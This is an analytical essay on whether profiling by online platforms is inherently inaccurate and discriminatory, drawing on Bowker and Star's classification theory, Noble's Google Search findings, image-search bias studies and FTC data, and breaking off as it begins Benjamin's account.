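# Profiling by online platforms: the critique that it is inherently inaccurate and discriminatory

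## What do platforms do when they profile people, and what is the objection?

Profiling is the automated inference of a person's traits, interests or likely behaviour from data about that person. Online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok profile their users to decide which advertisements, videos, posts or search results to show them. A platform may infer that a user is a woman in her thirties, that she is planning a trip, or only that she will probably watch the next video to the end.

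Some critical scholars argue that sorting people in this way is inherently inaccurate and discriminatory, so better data or software would not fix it. They often cite four books. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) studies official classifications such as the international list of causes of death and the race categories of apartheid South Africa. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) examines what Google Search returned for queries about Black women and girls. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) gathers cases from policing, health care and consumer technology in which systems that look neutral reproduce racial hierarchy. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) investigates automated decisions about welfare, housing and child protection in three parts of the United States.

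Only Noble's book is mainly about an online platform. Carrigan (2019), in *How machine learning veils human bias*, describes Eubanks's target as the promise that machine learning can counteract human bias in public administration. An argument that holds for a county office deciding which families to investigate may fail for an app deciding which shoes to advertise.

### From signals to inferences

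The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data used to "evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as health, interests or movements. A business that counts its customers by age and sex just to get an overview is not profiling them, according to the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, which advised the EU on data protection. The guidelines divide profiling into three stages: collecting data, analysing it for correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. Most of the dispute is about the third stage, because that is when the system attributes something to one person "based on the qualities of others who appear statistically similar".

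The fullest evidence of what platforms collect comes from answers that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) compelled companies to give. In December 2020 it ordered nine companies, including Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to describe their practices in 2019 and 2020. The FTC's *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024) reports the answers without identifying which company gave each one.

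Users give platforms some data directly, such as a birthday or an employer. Platforms also record users' searches and likes, the accounts they follow, and which videos they watch and for how long. The user's phone or computer sends its model, its internet address and often a location. Advertisers put pixels, small pieces of tracking code, on their own websites to report visitors' actions back to the platform. They also upload customer lists. Most of the companies that sold advertising bought further data sets, on household income for example, from data brokers and similar firms that trade in personal information.

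When the FTC asked the companies what attributes they held on users, some gave a short list and others sent spreadsheets with thousands of entries. Some could not or would not say where the information had come from. A company that doesn't know where an attribute came from will have difficulty checking whether it is true.

Those answers are six years old, and the list of signals has grown. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) includes conversations with the company's AI features among the data Meta uses to work out people's interests. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) points out that this includes what other people tell the AI about a user.

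Most of the nine companies inferred further facts from such signals, usually age, gender or interests. The rule can be as simple as putting someone who routinely reads or posts recipes in a "Food and Drink" segment, a named group that advertisers can pay to reach. The FTC also found interest segments that are close to demographic facts, such as "newlyweds", "divorce support" and "baby, kids and maternity". A few companies inferred household income or home ownership outright. But very few services reported collecting or inferring race or ethnicity, and a platform that has no data on users' race can discriminate by race only through some other variable.

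An inferred attribute is a new piece of personal data that the user never provided. Meta's *United States Regional Privacy Notice* lists such data under the heading "information derived from other Personal Information about you". Users can seldom see it. The FTC found only one company that let users download the advertising categories it had assigned them.

### What the inferences are for

In advertising, both the advertiser and the platform use the profile. The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement, which is called targeting. It might choose women aged 25 to 34 in Hamburg, people who visited its website last week, or a "lookalike" audience of people who resemble its existing customers. The platform then chooses which of those people see the advertisement. This step, called ad delivery, uses an auction that takes into account the platform's forecast of how each person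 will respond.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the advertiser or the platform chose to show someone an advertisement. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues studied 48,511 of the "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices that users in Germany received on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. The notices most often cited demographic traits or time and place. Interests and past behaviour appeared in about a third of the explanations on Instagram and 13 percent of those on YouTube. The platforms' public advertisement archives attributed every targeting criterion to the advertiser, even where controlled experiments showed that the platform's own software had added some of them. Benzaamia and colleagues also describe a wider shift in which AI systems, rather than advertisers, pick the attributes that best predict a response. The resulting audience can be skewed even if nobody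 chose to skew it.

Platforms also profile users to recommend content, which requires no advertiser. The system predicts how likely a user is to watch, like or share each candidate item and ranks the items accordingly. The prediction can use age, gender and location, some of them inferred, but several companies told the FTC that past engagement, including that of similar users, often carried the most weight. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, write that profiling also determines what a given user sees on search engines, online stores and news pages. Search differs slightly because the results also depend in large part on the query the user types.

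### Labels and learned representations

A profile can be a list of labels, such as female, 25 to 34 and interested in travel, and the person concerned could read it and say whether it was right. Large platforms now do much of their predicting with a learned representation, or "embedding", which is a row of numbers that a model computes for each user. An embedding is harder to read than a list of labels because the individual numbers aren't named.

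Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, explain how engineers at Meta compress many facts about a user into a short row of numbers. One part of the model, the "user tower", produces the numbers from facts such as the posts she shared, her average number of likes a day over the past month, and the order in which she took an interest in mixed martial arts, wrestling and jiu-jitsu. During training, a second part combines the numbers with other information, such as facts about a post, and predicts whether the user engaged with it. Training repeatedly adjusts both parts based on the prediction errors, so that the numbers come to hold whatever improves the predictions. The engineers then deploy only the user tower. Its output goes to ranking models across the company's products, which also use many other inputs, more than 20,000 in one case.

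Zheng and colleagues judge the numbers by how closely the resulting forecasts match what users did, and by live tests, in which the products' headline measures rose by between 0.10 and 0.28 percent. Gains of that size are worth having for a company with billions of users. But no one checks whether the numbers describe the user accurately, and the gains don't show whether any particular person would recognise herself in them.

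Other companies' systems are structured similarly. *Memento* (2026), on Meta's advertising, describes daily summaries of each user's history, typically 64 to 256 numbers long. *RankUp* (2026) covers advertising on Weixin, Tencent's Chinese messaging service, where each model uses more than 1,000 kinds of input to make 32 predictions.

Platforms still use labels, and these can feed into the numerical profiles. *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) lists demographics and curated interests among the inputs to Pinterest's user tower, so a wrong label can affect the numbers. The numbers can also encode information that nobody supplied as a label. If men and women tend to click on different things, a representation that predicts clicks well will probably encode a good deal about sex.

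The complaint that categories are crude applies to a profile like "female, interested in travel", but not to a row of unnamed numbers, which contains no categories that a person could fail to fit. Such a profile can still predict badly, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that models often perform worse for users with short histories.

### Counting errors

How inaccurate a profile is depends on what one counts. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 100 of whom own a dog, and it places 150 users in a segment called "dog owners".

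| | Own a dog | Do not own a dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the segment | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not in the segment | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all users who have the trait, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. The 90 people labeled as dog owners who have no dog are false positives, and the 40 owners the system missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of labeled people who have the trait, here 60 of 150, or 40 percent. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, here 40 ÷ 10 = 4, so dog owners are four times as common in the segment as among all users.

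This targeting should please a pet-food company, because the 150 users labelled as dog owners include 60 who own dogs, while 150 users picked at random would include about 15. But for any one user with that label, it is more likely to be wrong than right. The platform could truthfully say that it classifies 87 percent of users correctly (60 + 810 out of 1,000), but this figure means very little, since a system that labelled nobody a dog owner would be correct for 90 percent.

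Base rates also make it risky to compare labels by lift. If half of all users are women, the label "female" cannot have a lift above 2, however accurate the inference is. A label for a trait that one user in a hundred has might reach a lift of 20 and still be wrong about four out of five of the people given it. The same arithmetic applies whether the label predicts an action, such as a click, or infers a trait, such as owning a dog.

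### Four claims in one objection

"Inherently inaccurate and discriminatory" packs several claims together, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

One objection is that the categories do not fit people. A system that offers only "male" and "female" has no true label for a non-binary user, however precise it becomes. Noble raised a related worry in the magazine Nautilus, that Facebook assigned users an identity behind the scenes while not letting them select one for themselves.

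The claim that inferences are often wrong is simpler and can be measured, but "often" is vague. Precision of 40 percent would be unacceptable in a medical record but is good enough for targeting ads at dog owners, so a critic has to say what an inference is for before calling it inaccurate.

A third claim is that errors and losses fall unequally. Suppose that 80 of the 100 dog owners belong to an ethnic majority and 20 to a minority, and that the system finds 54 of the 80 but only 6 of the 20. It then misses about a third of the owners in the majority and 70 percent of those in the minority, while every figure in the table stays the same. Milano and Prunkl argue that such gaps are to be expected because a system that learns from statistics learns least about groups for which the data are sparse or poor. People can also lose out when the system makes no error. For example, a platform might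 correctly infer that a user is a woman and, for that reason, not show her an advertisement for a well-paid job.

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule or system that is neutral on its face burdens one group more, whatever the intent. Much of the argument about platforms is about proxies, variables that stand in for others, as a postcode can stand in for race. Facebook once let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from their interest in race-related content. Nautilus observed that this opened a possible loophole, because the company could say it was filtering users by interest and not by race. The FTC warns that individually harmless categories can combine into proxies for sensitive ones.

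The boldest claim is that none of these faults can be removed. Phan and Wark, writing in 2021 about Facebook's ethnic-affinity categories, call discrimination a function "inherent to algorithmic culture". Facebook's decision to drop the categories does not reassure them, because they see the categories as the ordinary way platforms group people. Their claim gets some of its force from the two meanings of "discriminate". It can mean to tell apart, which every profiling system must do, or to treat unjustly, which has to be shown separately. Others claim less. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, says that profiling "can" perpetuate stereotypes and that it leads to inaccurate predictions "in some cases". Milano and Prunkl argue only that purely technical solutions are unavailable, which leaves room for legal and institutional ones. To show that the faults cannot be repaired,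 critics need more than bad cases, however many there are. They need an argument about what any profiling system must do, whoever builds it and whatever rules it operates under.

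## Why do Bowker and Star hold that categories never quite fit people?

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) make the most general argument that categories cannot fit perfectly. They treat a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. For instance, governments sort deaths by cause to count them and compare countries. A box good enough for counting deaths may be of little use for explaining a particular death.

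### What a perfect system would need

An ideal classification would meet three requirements. It would apply consistent principles, such as filing letters by the date they arrived. Each thing would belong in exactly one class. It would also be complete, with a place for everything in its domain. No working system that Bowker and Star examined met these requirements, and they doubt that any could.

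Bowker and Star's main example is the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list for recording illnesses and causes of death. It sorts them by at least four overlapping principles. The original list had some 200 diseases because the census sheets of the day had no room for more. Longer lists are harder to use. A 1927 manual on deaths with several causes listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and full instructions for using them would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Most doctors find death certificates boring to fill in and fall back on favourite categories. When an autopsy is done, its findings often differ from what the doctor wrote. A doctor may also record a suicide as a stroke if the family will see the certificate.

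Better design could not have avoided all of these problems, because fine categories take longer to fill in and people fill them in carelessly, while coarse ones lose distinctions that somebody needs. Star and a colleague had earlier found this conflict at a health insurer, where doctors wanted fine categories to bill for each procedure and data-entry staff wanted broad ones.

However, the argument generalises from cases, and its standard is strict. A segment of dog owners would fall short of the ideal whether it was accurate for 99 people in 100 or only 40. The claim that categories never quite fit is therefore compatible with almost any error rate, and anyone who cites Bowker and Star to show that profiles are *often* wrong still needs evidence of the error rate.

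### Definitions, typical cases and leftovers

People decide what belongs in a category in two ways. An Aristotelian category has a definition. A triangle, for example, is a polygon with three sides, and every shape either meets that test or fails it. In a prototypical category, people compare things with a best example. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people recognise a chair by comparing it with a typical chair, and that no single list of features has to cover everything they would call a chair. Membership in this kind of category is a matter of degree, so a kitchen chair clearly belongs while a beanbag is arguable.

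Bowker and Star find that working systems routinely mix the two. A form requires a definite answer, but the person filling it in goes by resemblance. This gives power to whoever does the sorting, because an official can cite the rule in one case and a general impression in the next.

Some scholars would like people to be categorised more by resemblance and less by definition. In *Prototype Theory*, Fox considers Rosch's approach as an alternative way to categorise sex and gender, given the long-standing complaint from feminists and others that classical categories have rigid boundaries. Resemblance is more flexible, but somebody has to choose the typical woman, and women who are unlike her may then count as doubtful cases.

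Anything that fits no other category goes into a residual category, the "other" or "unknown" that nearly every form contains. In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) lists common labels such as "not stated", "don't know" and "none of the above". One label can cover people with nothing in common. "None of the above" might include both someone whose answer is shameful or stigmatised and someone whose condition nobody has yet discovered.

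A group's size often decides whether its members end up in a leftover category. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories for jobs that too few people hold, and Star points out that such a rule would make the prime minister a leftover. The designers of the disease classification scattered their leftover categories through the list and put none at the top level, so that uncertainty would not pile up on one disease or one place. For people in a leftover category, it matters a great deal how many others share it. Star contrasts someone who is "other" alongside 20 million more with a lone teenager who had Kaposi's sarcoma in 1979, before doctors recognised the cancer as a common sign of AIDS. The first person could join a social movement, while the teenager would probably believe that he was the only one.

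### How a category comes to look like a fact

People stop seeing the categories they use every day as choices. Bowker and Star call this naturalisation. The longer a group works with a category, the less its members remember that someone once argued over it. By then the decision may be built into software or stored in an archive that no one reads.

A related process, which they call convergence, is a bigger problem for anyone checking whether a category is accurate, because people and institutions adjust to a label until it becomes true. Once censors have rated a film X, the director has every reason to make it explicit enough to fit the rating. If clinics record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, schizophrenia will look like a purely chemical disorder, because no one is collecting evidence of anything else. So a good match between label and person does not prove that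 the label was right when somebody first applied it.

Bowker and Star use the term "torque" for the strain people feel when a category does not match their lives and twists their biographies. They first develop the idea from accounts of tuberculosis patients, who might spend years in a sanatorium while their own plans conflicted with the doctors' tests and timetables. Their most extreme case is race classification in South Africa.

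### Sorting a country by race

The Population Registration Act of 1950 required the South African state to assign everyone a race. The main groups were European, Asiatic, Coloured (the official term for people of mixed race) and "Bantu" (the government's word for Black Africans). The Group Areas Act of the same year restricted where people could live and work by race. Other laws applied the racial categories to schools, voting, sex and ambulances. Officials based the first assignments on the 1951 census returns.

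A system that reached so far into daily life needed a clear definition of race, but there was no scientific one. At first the authorities relied on "appearance" and "general acceptance" and ruled out descent as the deciding test. Bowker and Star suggest this was probably because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable African ancestry. A board hearing a claim to be white first looked at the claimant. Claimants who looked obviously white were legally presumed to be white, while those who obviously did not had no chance. In all other cases, the board asked whether other people generally accepted the claimant as white.

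The law thus required an Aristotelian answer, which officials reached by comparing people with a prototype. They ran combs through people's hair, or pushed in a pencil to see whether it stayed. Some felt earlobes, on the theory that Africans had softer ones. Others asked whether a person slept in a bed or on the floor. According to one account from the 1950s, the average investigation took about twelve minutes.

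Anyone who objected to a classification had thirty days to appeal. About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, by Bowker and Star's count, and few succeeded. By May 1956, officials had dealt with 18,469 disputed cases and classed 1,182 people as white. Judges upheld the board in only one of ten reported court cases on the merits of a reclassification. Those ten claimants had the money and stamina to reach a court, so their success rate can't be applied to everyone else, but it suggests that the board was misapplying even its own test.

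An appeal took fourteen months on average, and the wait could damage the case. A child whom the state had classed as Coloured could not attend a white school. If her parents sent her to a Coloured school in the meantime, her attendance could count as evidence that she was Coloured. One Cape Town family received that classification in 1961. The elder daughter postponed her marriage to a white man, and the younger left her white school and studied by correspondence for eight years to avoid harming the appeal. The family eventually won, after a stranger who had read about them in a newspaper lent them the money.

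"General acceptance" was circular in the same way. It depended on a person's neighbours, workmates and friends, but the law used race to decide who those could be. Officials assigned a race, which determined where the person lived and studied, and the board then treated the result as proof of race. Some people used this loop to their advantage. Graham Watson, who studied a Cape Town school in the 1960s, described how a light-skinned person might get a job reserved for whites at an employer that was not strict about identity cards, move to a mixed neighbourhood and start attending a white church. After some years, this record of acceptance could support a claim to be white.

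Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, had a Coloured father and a white mother and was classified as white at birth. Under apartheid the authorities reclassified him as Coloured, then changed his race twice more as he moved house and married women of different races. When he was fifty, they made him Coloured again. This fifth classification allowed him to live with his children and his Asian wife, whom officials had also reclassified as Coloured. Neither his ancestry nor his body explains these changes.

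Sandra Laing's case shows that correcting a record may achieve little. She grew up with white parents, and her white school expelled her when she was ten because of her appearance. After two years of appeals, the state declared her white again, but white parents still did not want her in class with their children. She later lived with a Black man and applied for another reclassification to make the relationship legal.

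All these people were near a boundary between racial categories. The South African Institute of Race Relations called them a "small minority" whose appearance, associations and descent did not coincide. Officials had no such difficulty classifying most Black South Africans, whom apartheid treated worst. A register with no disputed entries would have made the system more efficient but no more just. Bowker and Star give vivid evidence of misfit, but the greatest harm came from what the state did with the categories, including to people it classified without doubt.

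### Unavoidable and dangerous

Bowker and Star write that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They consider this inescapable and "not bad, but dangerous", and they do not propose that people stop classifying. Being classified can even help people. Hospital accounts used to bundle nurses' work into the price of the room, so a group at the University of Iowa listed 336 things that nurses do, to make the work visible. The list also made nurses easier to monitor, as its designers knew.

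The American census posed a similar dilemma in the 1990s. Multiracial Americans marched on Washington for a category that did not force them to choose between parts of themselves. Many civil rights groups opposed them, because discrimination against people with any Black ancestry was real and fighting it required statistics. In 1997 the government let people tick more than one race but refused to add a "multiracial" box. The civil rights groups' worry applies to platforms too. Very few of the services that the FTC questioned held data on race, and a company without it will struggle to tell whether its advertisements reach Black and white users equally.

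Bowker and Star ask for better classification. They want designers to keep a term ambiguous where different groups need to read it differently. They also want designers to record who chose the categories and why, so that later users can reopen the decision, and to watch who ends up in "other" and who has the power to put them there. The aim is a "living classification" that people can revise as circumstances change. These proposals would not produce a perfect fit, but they assume that some systems are much better than others, which makes the book awkward support for the claim that profiling cannot be fixed.

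### From identity cards to user profiles

Bowker and Star end their chapter on apartheid by observing that many information systems build profiles of individuals from numerous categories, but that few classify people as globally or as consequentially as apartheid did.

Their account fits the gender field of an advertising system well. If the field allows "male", "female" and "unknown", then "unknown" is a typical residual category. It may hold people who declined to answer, new users about whom the system has little data, households that share one account, and non-binary users who have told the platform their gender. An advertiser who excludes "unknown" to save money excludes all of these people.

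The field also mixes definition with resemblance, much as the race boards did. A company can train a model on users who have stated their gender, then use it to score everyone else by how closely their behaviour resembles that of the women in the sample. A user might score 0.62, but the advertiser needs a yes or a no, so the company picks a cut-off. A woman who mostly watches videos about engines may score below it. The category "female" fits her, but the model's inference is wrong. Better data could help her, but not a non-binary user, for whom the field has no true label. Bowker and Star do not measure how often such inferences fail.

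The stakes differ too. Bowker and Star suggest asking of any label who controls it, whether it can be undone, and how much of a person's life it covers. A South African's racial classification under apartheid covered nearly everything and took more than a year to contest. An advertising label like "interested in travel" covers very little, and the system may drop it next month without an appeal. But platform users can have less control. A South African could read her classification on her identity card and had thirty days to object, whereas most of the companies the FTC questioned gave users no way to download the advertising categories assigned to them.

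People can also be harmed without being put in a formal category. In the 1980s American insurers could not lawfully refuse people for being gay, but Star describes how they could turn down single men aged 18 to 40 who lived in the Castro, a gay neighbourhood of San Francisco. The insurers were betting that such men were gay and therefore more likely to develop AIDS. Platform profiling is much more like this than like the work of the race boards. The harm did not depend on a category fitting badly, because the insurers could have been right about most of the men and still have denied them health insurance for a trait that the law protected.

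Learned representations are the hardest case for the theory because they describe each user with a row of unnamed numbers, with no mutually exclusive classes and no "other" category for people who don't fit. Two users can be alike in some respects and different in others without anyone deciding which kind of person either is. Companies also recompute the numbers as behaviour changes, in some systems every day. On the face of it, this is the living classification that Bowker and Star wanted, one that could "reconfigure the world on the fly".

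Profiling by trained models fits poorly with Bowker and Star's other proposals. An engineer can explain how the training worked but usually cannot point to the decision that placed one user near another, so users have little they can ask to have reconsidered. Categories also remain in the inputs and outputs. The inputs may include labels such as gender, as they do at Pinterest, and engineers have to define what counts as engagement before a model can learn to predict it. The output again sorts users into those who see the job advertisement and those who do not. Convergence is also possible, because a user can click only on what the system has shown her, and her clicks then become evidence of what she likes. Users with short histories form something like a residual category, since the models often perform worse for them, as Meta's engineers acknowledge.

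## What did Noble find in Google Search, and what does it show?

Bowker and Star asked how well a category fits the person placed in it, while Safiya Noble, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, studies what other people see when they look that category up. *Algorithms of Oppression* (Noble, 2018) argues that Google has shown its users demeaning stereotypes of women and people of colour, above all of Black girls, and that users take them for neutral information. Noble worked in marketing and advertising for twelve years before becoming an academic, and she explains these results largely in terms of advertising.

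### The searches

In 2009 a friend suggested that Noble google "black girls". She did, and got pornography, although the query did not include the word "porn". It happened again in the autumn of 2010 or the spring of 2011 (the book gives both dates), when she was looking for something her stepdaughter and nieces might enjoy.

The results page Noble examined most closely is from 18 September 2011. Her *Google Search* (2013) counts five of the first ten results as sexualising Black girls. Three others were blogs about the social or cultural lives of Black women and girls, and one was for a British band of white men called Black Girls. Every advertisement beside the results was also sexual.

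To cover other groups, Noble ran dozens of searches combining the US census's racial and ethnic categories with gender. In the Social Science Bites interview *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024), she recalled that Black, Latina and Asian girls came up "almost exclusively" as pornography or sexual commodities. That overstates what she found on the September 2011 page, where she counted half the results as such.

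She also recorded how Google suggested completing unfinished questions. Suggestions for "why are black women so" included "angry", "loud", "mean" and "lazy", but also "attractive" and "confident". She found the associations for searches containing "white" more positive. An image search for "professor style" in 2015 showed nobody who looked like her, a Black professor. A search for "Jew" returned antisemitic and Holocaust-denial sites on the first page, and in 2012 the results were still a mixture of antisemitic and informative pages.

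### A murderer and a hairdresser

In June 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof’s Fateful Google Search* quotes the manifesto he posted online, in which he wrote that news about the killing of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager, had led him to type "black on White crime" into Google. The first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page about Black people murdering white people. Noble asks why Google did not send him to the FBI's figures, which show that white people commit most of the violence against white Americans.

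The wording of the query probably explains much of the result. Noble told Colorlines in *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results* that the phrase "black on white crime" tends to appear on white supremacist and neo-Nazi sites. A search engine that looks for pages containing the phrase will find those sites but may miss government statistics, because government statisticians have little reason to use it. Someone who already half believes a false claim and searches using its supporters' terms is therefore likely to find pages that support it.

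Noble relies on Roof's own account of his search, and even a perfect record of the search could not show that the results led him to murder. Pacific Standard's reviewer, who admires the book, concedes that Roof may have wanted confirmation and would have scrolled until he found it.

Noble also interviewed Kandis, who ran a Black hair salon in a prestigious American college town. Kandis blamed the review site Yelp for making her business hard to find and for taking away her control over how it appeared. The university's retreat from affirmative action also hurt her business, which depended on Black customers nearby, and one interview cannot show how much each cause contributed.

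### Why such results rise to the top

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, designed PageRank to treat a link from one web page to another as a vote, so a page rises if many other pages link to it. Users' clicks also affect later rankings. Noble objects that some groups have more influence over the results than others. Pornography companies can hire search engine optimisers, who rewrite pages and arrange links so that a client's site rises. Black girls don't have the money to do this, and even if all of them searched for pages about themselves, people looking for pornography would outnumber them.

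Google earns its money from advertisers, who bid to appear beside particular keywords. Noble holds that advertising also influences the unpaid results, but her evidence for this is weaker. Search optimisers can raise a site's ranking without paying Google, and she describes them as often working against the company. Her view does have support from Brin and Page, who wrote as graduate students that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". But they were predicting a conflict of interest, which may not be the reason pornography appeared in the results for "black girls".

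Someone at Google could have noticed the problem by searching for "black girls." Noble told Social Science Bites that such checks are unlikely at a company where 3 percent of the staff are Black or Latino. Her claim is plausible, but testing it would require comparing companies with different workforces.

Finally, users trust search results. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, 73 percent of search engine users said that most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy, and about 62 percent did not know that paid and unpaid results differ. Noble thinks this trust makes a stereotype more harmful in search results than in an advertisement, which readers discount.

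### What this has to do with profiling

Hardly any of this depends on a profile of the person searching. Noble had expected the Black feminist writing she read on her laptop to change her results for "black girls", but it did not. She was logged in to her own account when she searched for "professor style". She draws on a 2011 study by Martin Feuz, Matthew Fuller and Felix Stalder to conclude that different people get much the same results, and that personalisation mainly sorts users into groups for advertisers.

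So Noble's best-known finding is not an example of a platform profiling a user inaccurately. Either Google had inferred nothing about her that affected the results, or what it had inferred did not improve them. A more accurate profile might have removed the pornography from her results while leaving it in everyone else's.

Her argument is still relevant to profiling in another way. A ranking based on links and clicks shows each searcher what suited most earlier users, and a recommendation system that predicts from similar users' behaviour can do the same to anyone with unusual tastes. In both cases a small group has little influence on the data. The harm differs, though, because a wrong label in an advertising profile affects the user who has it, while search results can harm a Black girl who never uses Google if her classmates do. Latanya Sweeney's study of the advertisements shown beside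 people's names is closer to profiling, because those advertisements attached the stereotype to named individuals.

### Are a few screenshots enough?

Noble writes that she uses "only a handful of illustrative searches" to raise awareness. She reads each page of results closely in light of how American media have historically portrayed Black women, and defends this method as offering more than numbers. These searches prove that Google returned the pages she describes, and even one bad page can matter a good deal, since most people never look past the first. But hand-picked queries cannot show how common such results were, or how much worse one group fared than another. To measure that, researchers have to choose queries by a rule and compare the results with an outside standard.

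In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington compared the share of women in the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations with American labour statistics. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) repeats their findings that women made up 11 percent of the pictures for "CEO" but 27 percent of actual chief executives, and 25 percent of the pictures for authors but 56 percent of actual authors. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) reports that, overall, the images exaggerated gender stereotypes, making occupations that people regard as male look more male than they were and those regarded as female look more female.

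The Washington team also found that participants gave better ratings to pictures of people whose gender matched the stereotype for the job, apparently without realising it. This matters for Noble's causal argument because a search engine that learns from users' choices would learn the stereotype from them, even with no advertiser involved. Seeing skewed results also shifted participants' estimates of how many women work in an occupation by about 7 percent, at least briefly.

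Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues did a much larger study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024). They examined more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", along with billions of words from the same platforms. Gender bias was more common in the images than in the text. In an experiment, people who googled pictures of occupations had more biased beliefs afterwards than people who googled written descriptions.

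Guilbeault and colleagues' *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025) found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. The gap was widest for well-paid, high-status occupations. ChatGPT reproduced the distortion, making women younger and less experienced in the CVs it wrote and favouring older men when it rated applicants. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a search engine may therefore get the same distortion, without a page of other results to compare it with.

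These studies give good support to the general claim that online images misrepresent groups, but much less to Noble's central case, the pornography she saw in searches for Black girls in 2011. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* notes that researchers have studied race in image search even less than gender. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers* (2019), which compared pictures of four professions with labour statistics, found no adult images, presumably because Bing's "safe search" filter was on. An audit designed like that could not have detected what Noble saw. Her own searches remain the main evidence for it.

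### Does Google only hold up a mirror?

Google usually defends its results by saying that they reflect what is on the web and what people look for. It told NPR (2017) that its suggested searches depend partly on how popular and recent a search term is. When Jewish groups complained about the results for "Jew", the company advised people to search for "Jewish people" instead, saying that antisemites had taken over the word "Jew".

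Noble has two replies. The first is that somebody who types "black girls" has not asked for pornography, so its popularity with other people does not make it the right answer for her. The second is that Google can change a ranking when it wants to. Researchers at Harvard found in 2002 that it was already filtering out neo-Nazi sites in countries where the law required it. The second reply refutes the claim that Google is powerless, but it does not show that the company caused the original ranking.

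The image studies further complicate the mirror defence. The share of women in the pictures does not match their share of the workforce, so the results do not mirror society, though they could still mirror the web. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same kinds of distortion on Wikipedia and IMDb, so much of it is probably already in the pictures people publish before Google ranks them. Changing only the ranking method might therefore make little difference unless the company deliberately corrected for the skew.

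Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, sets aside the question of who is at fault and treats a search engine as a system for classifying information, much like a library catalogue. Suppose a library's shelf on Britain holds only books about England. Each book may be accurate, but the shelf gives a false picture of Britain. On this view, a page of results can misrepresent Black girls even if no engineer is prejudiced and every link works as its publisher intended. Checking each result for accuracy would therefore miss the problem. Habgood-Coote traces such failures to the design of the search engine, the behaviour of its users and the society around both.

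### What Google changed

By August 2012 Google had altered its algorithm, and pornography no longer dominated the results for "black girls", but searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned it. Google later cleaned up the results for Roof's query as well, according to *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018) by the SPLC, a civil rights group that had publicised those results. When Noble's book came out, a historian at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers objected in the institute's name that the searches in the book's publicity did not give the results described. He then admitted that he had not read the book, and apologised. Noble says in the book that her searches date from 2009 to 2015 and that readers should treat them as history.

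Noble objects that Google makes these changes one at a time, after a scholar or journalist has embarrassed it. This is a fair complaint about who does the checking, but the changes also show that those particular faults could be fixed. Noble herself rejects the idea that racist results are impossible to correct. When she calls algorithmic oppression "fundamental to the operating system of the web", she means that new cases will keep appearing as long as an advertising company organises public information. This claim is about a business model, so it would not apply to a search engine with a different one, and it does not directly support the view that every system of categories must discriminate.

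### Search engines run by librarians

Noble proposes having more search engines, each with a clear purpose. People could go on using Google to shop, while librarians, teachers and scholars would curate others without advertising. She also wants governments to break up the largest technology companies and hold them responsible for harm, as they do carmakers and drug companies. She told Social Science Bites that tools such as ChatGPT were a step in the wrong direction because they make it harder to tell advertising from reliable information.

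Removing the advertisers would deal with the conflict of interest that Brin and Page predicted, but search engines would still need to classify. Librarians have often done this badly, and Noble cites a long record of catalogues that misrepresented women, Black people, Jews and Roma. The advantage of a public catalogue is that outsiders can read its categories and argue about them, though this can be slow. Campaigners spent two years trying to get the Library of Congress to stop using the heading "illegal aliens".

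## How, on Benjamin's account, can a system that never uses race discriminate by race?

Noble's searches included race in the query, such as "black girls" typed into Google. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton University, also studies systems into which nobody has entered a race. *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to her book *Race After Technology*, uses that phrase for new technologies that reproduce existing inequalities while seeming more objective than the discrimination of the past. The phrase alludes to Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, and to Michelle Alexander's book *The New Jim Crow*, which argues that the label "criminal" now has a similar effect without mentioning race.

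This definition does not require intent. Benjamin says that readers will mostly find people who want objectivity, efficiency and profit, rather than racist programmers scheming in dark corners of the web.

### Four forms

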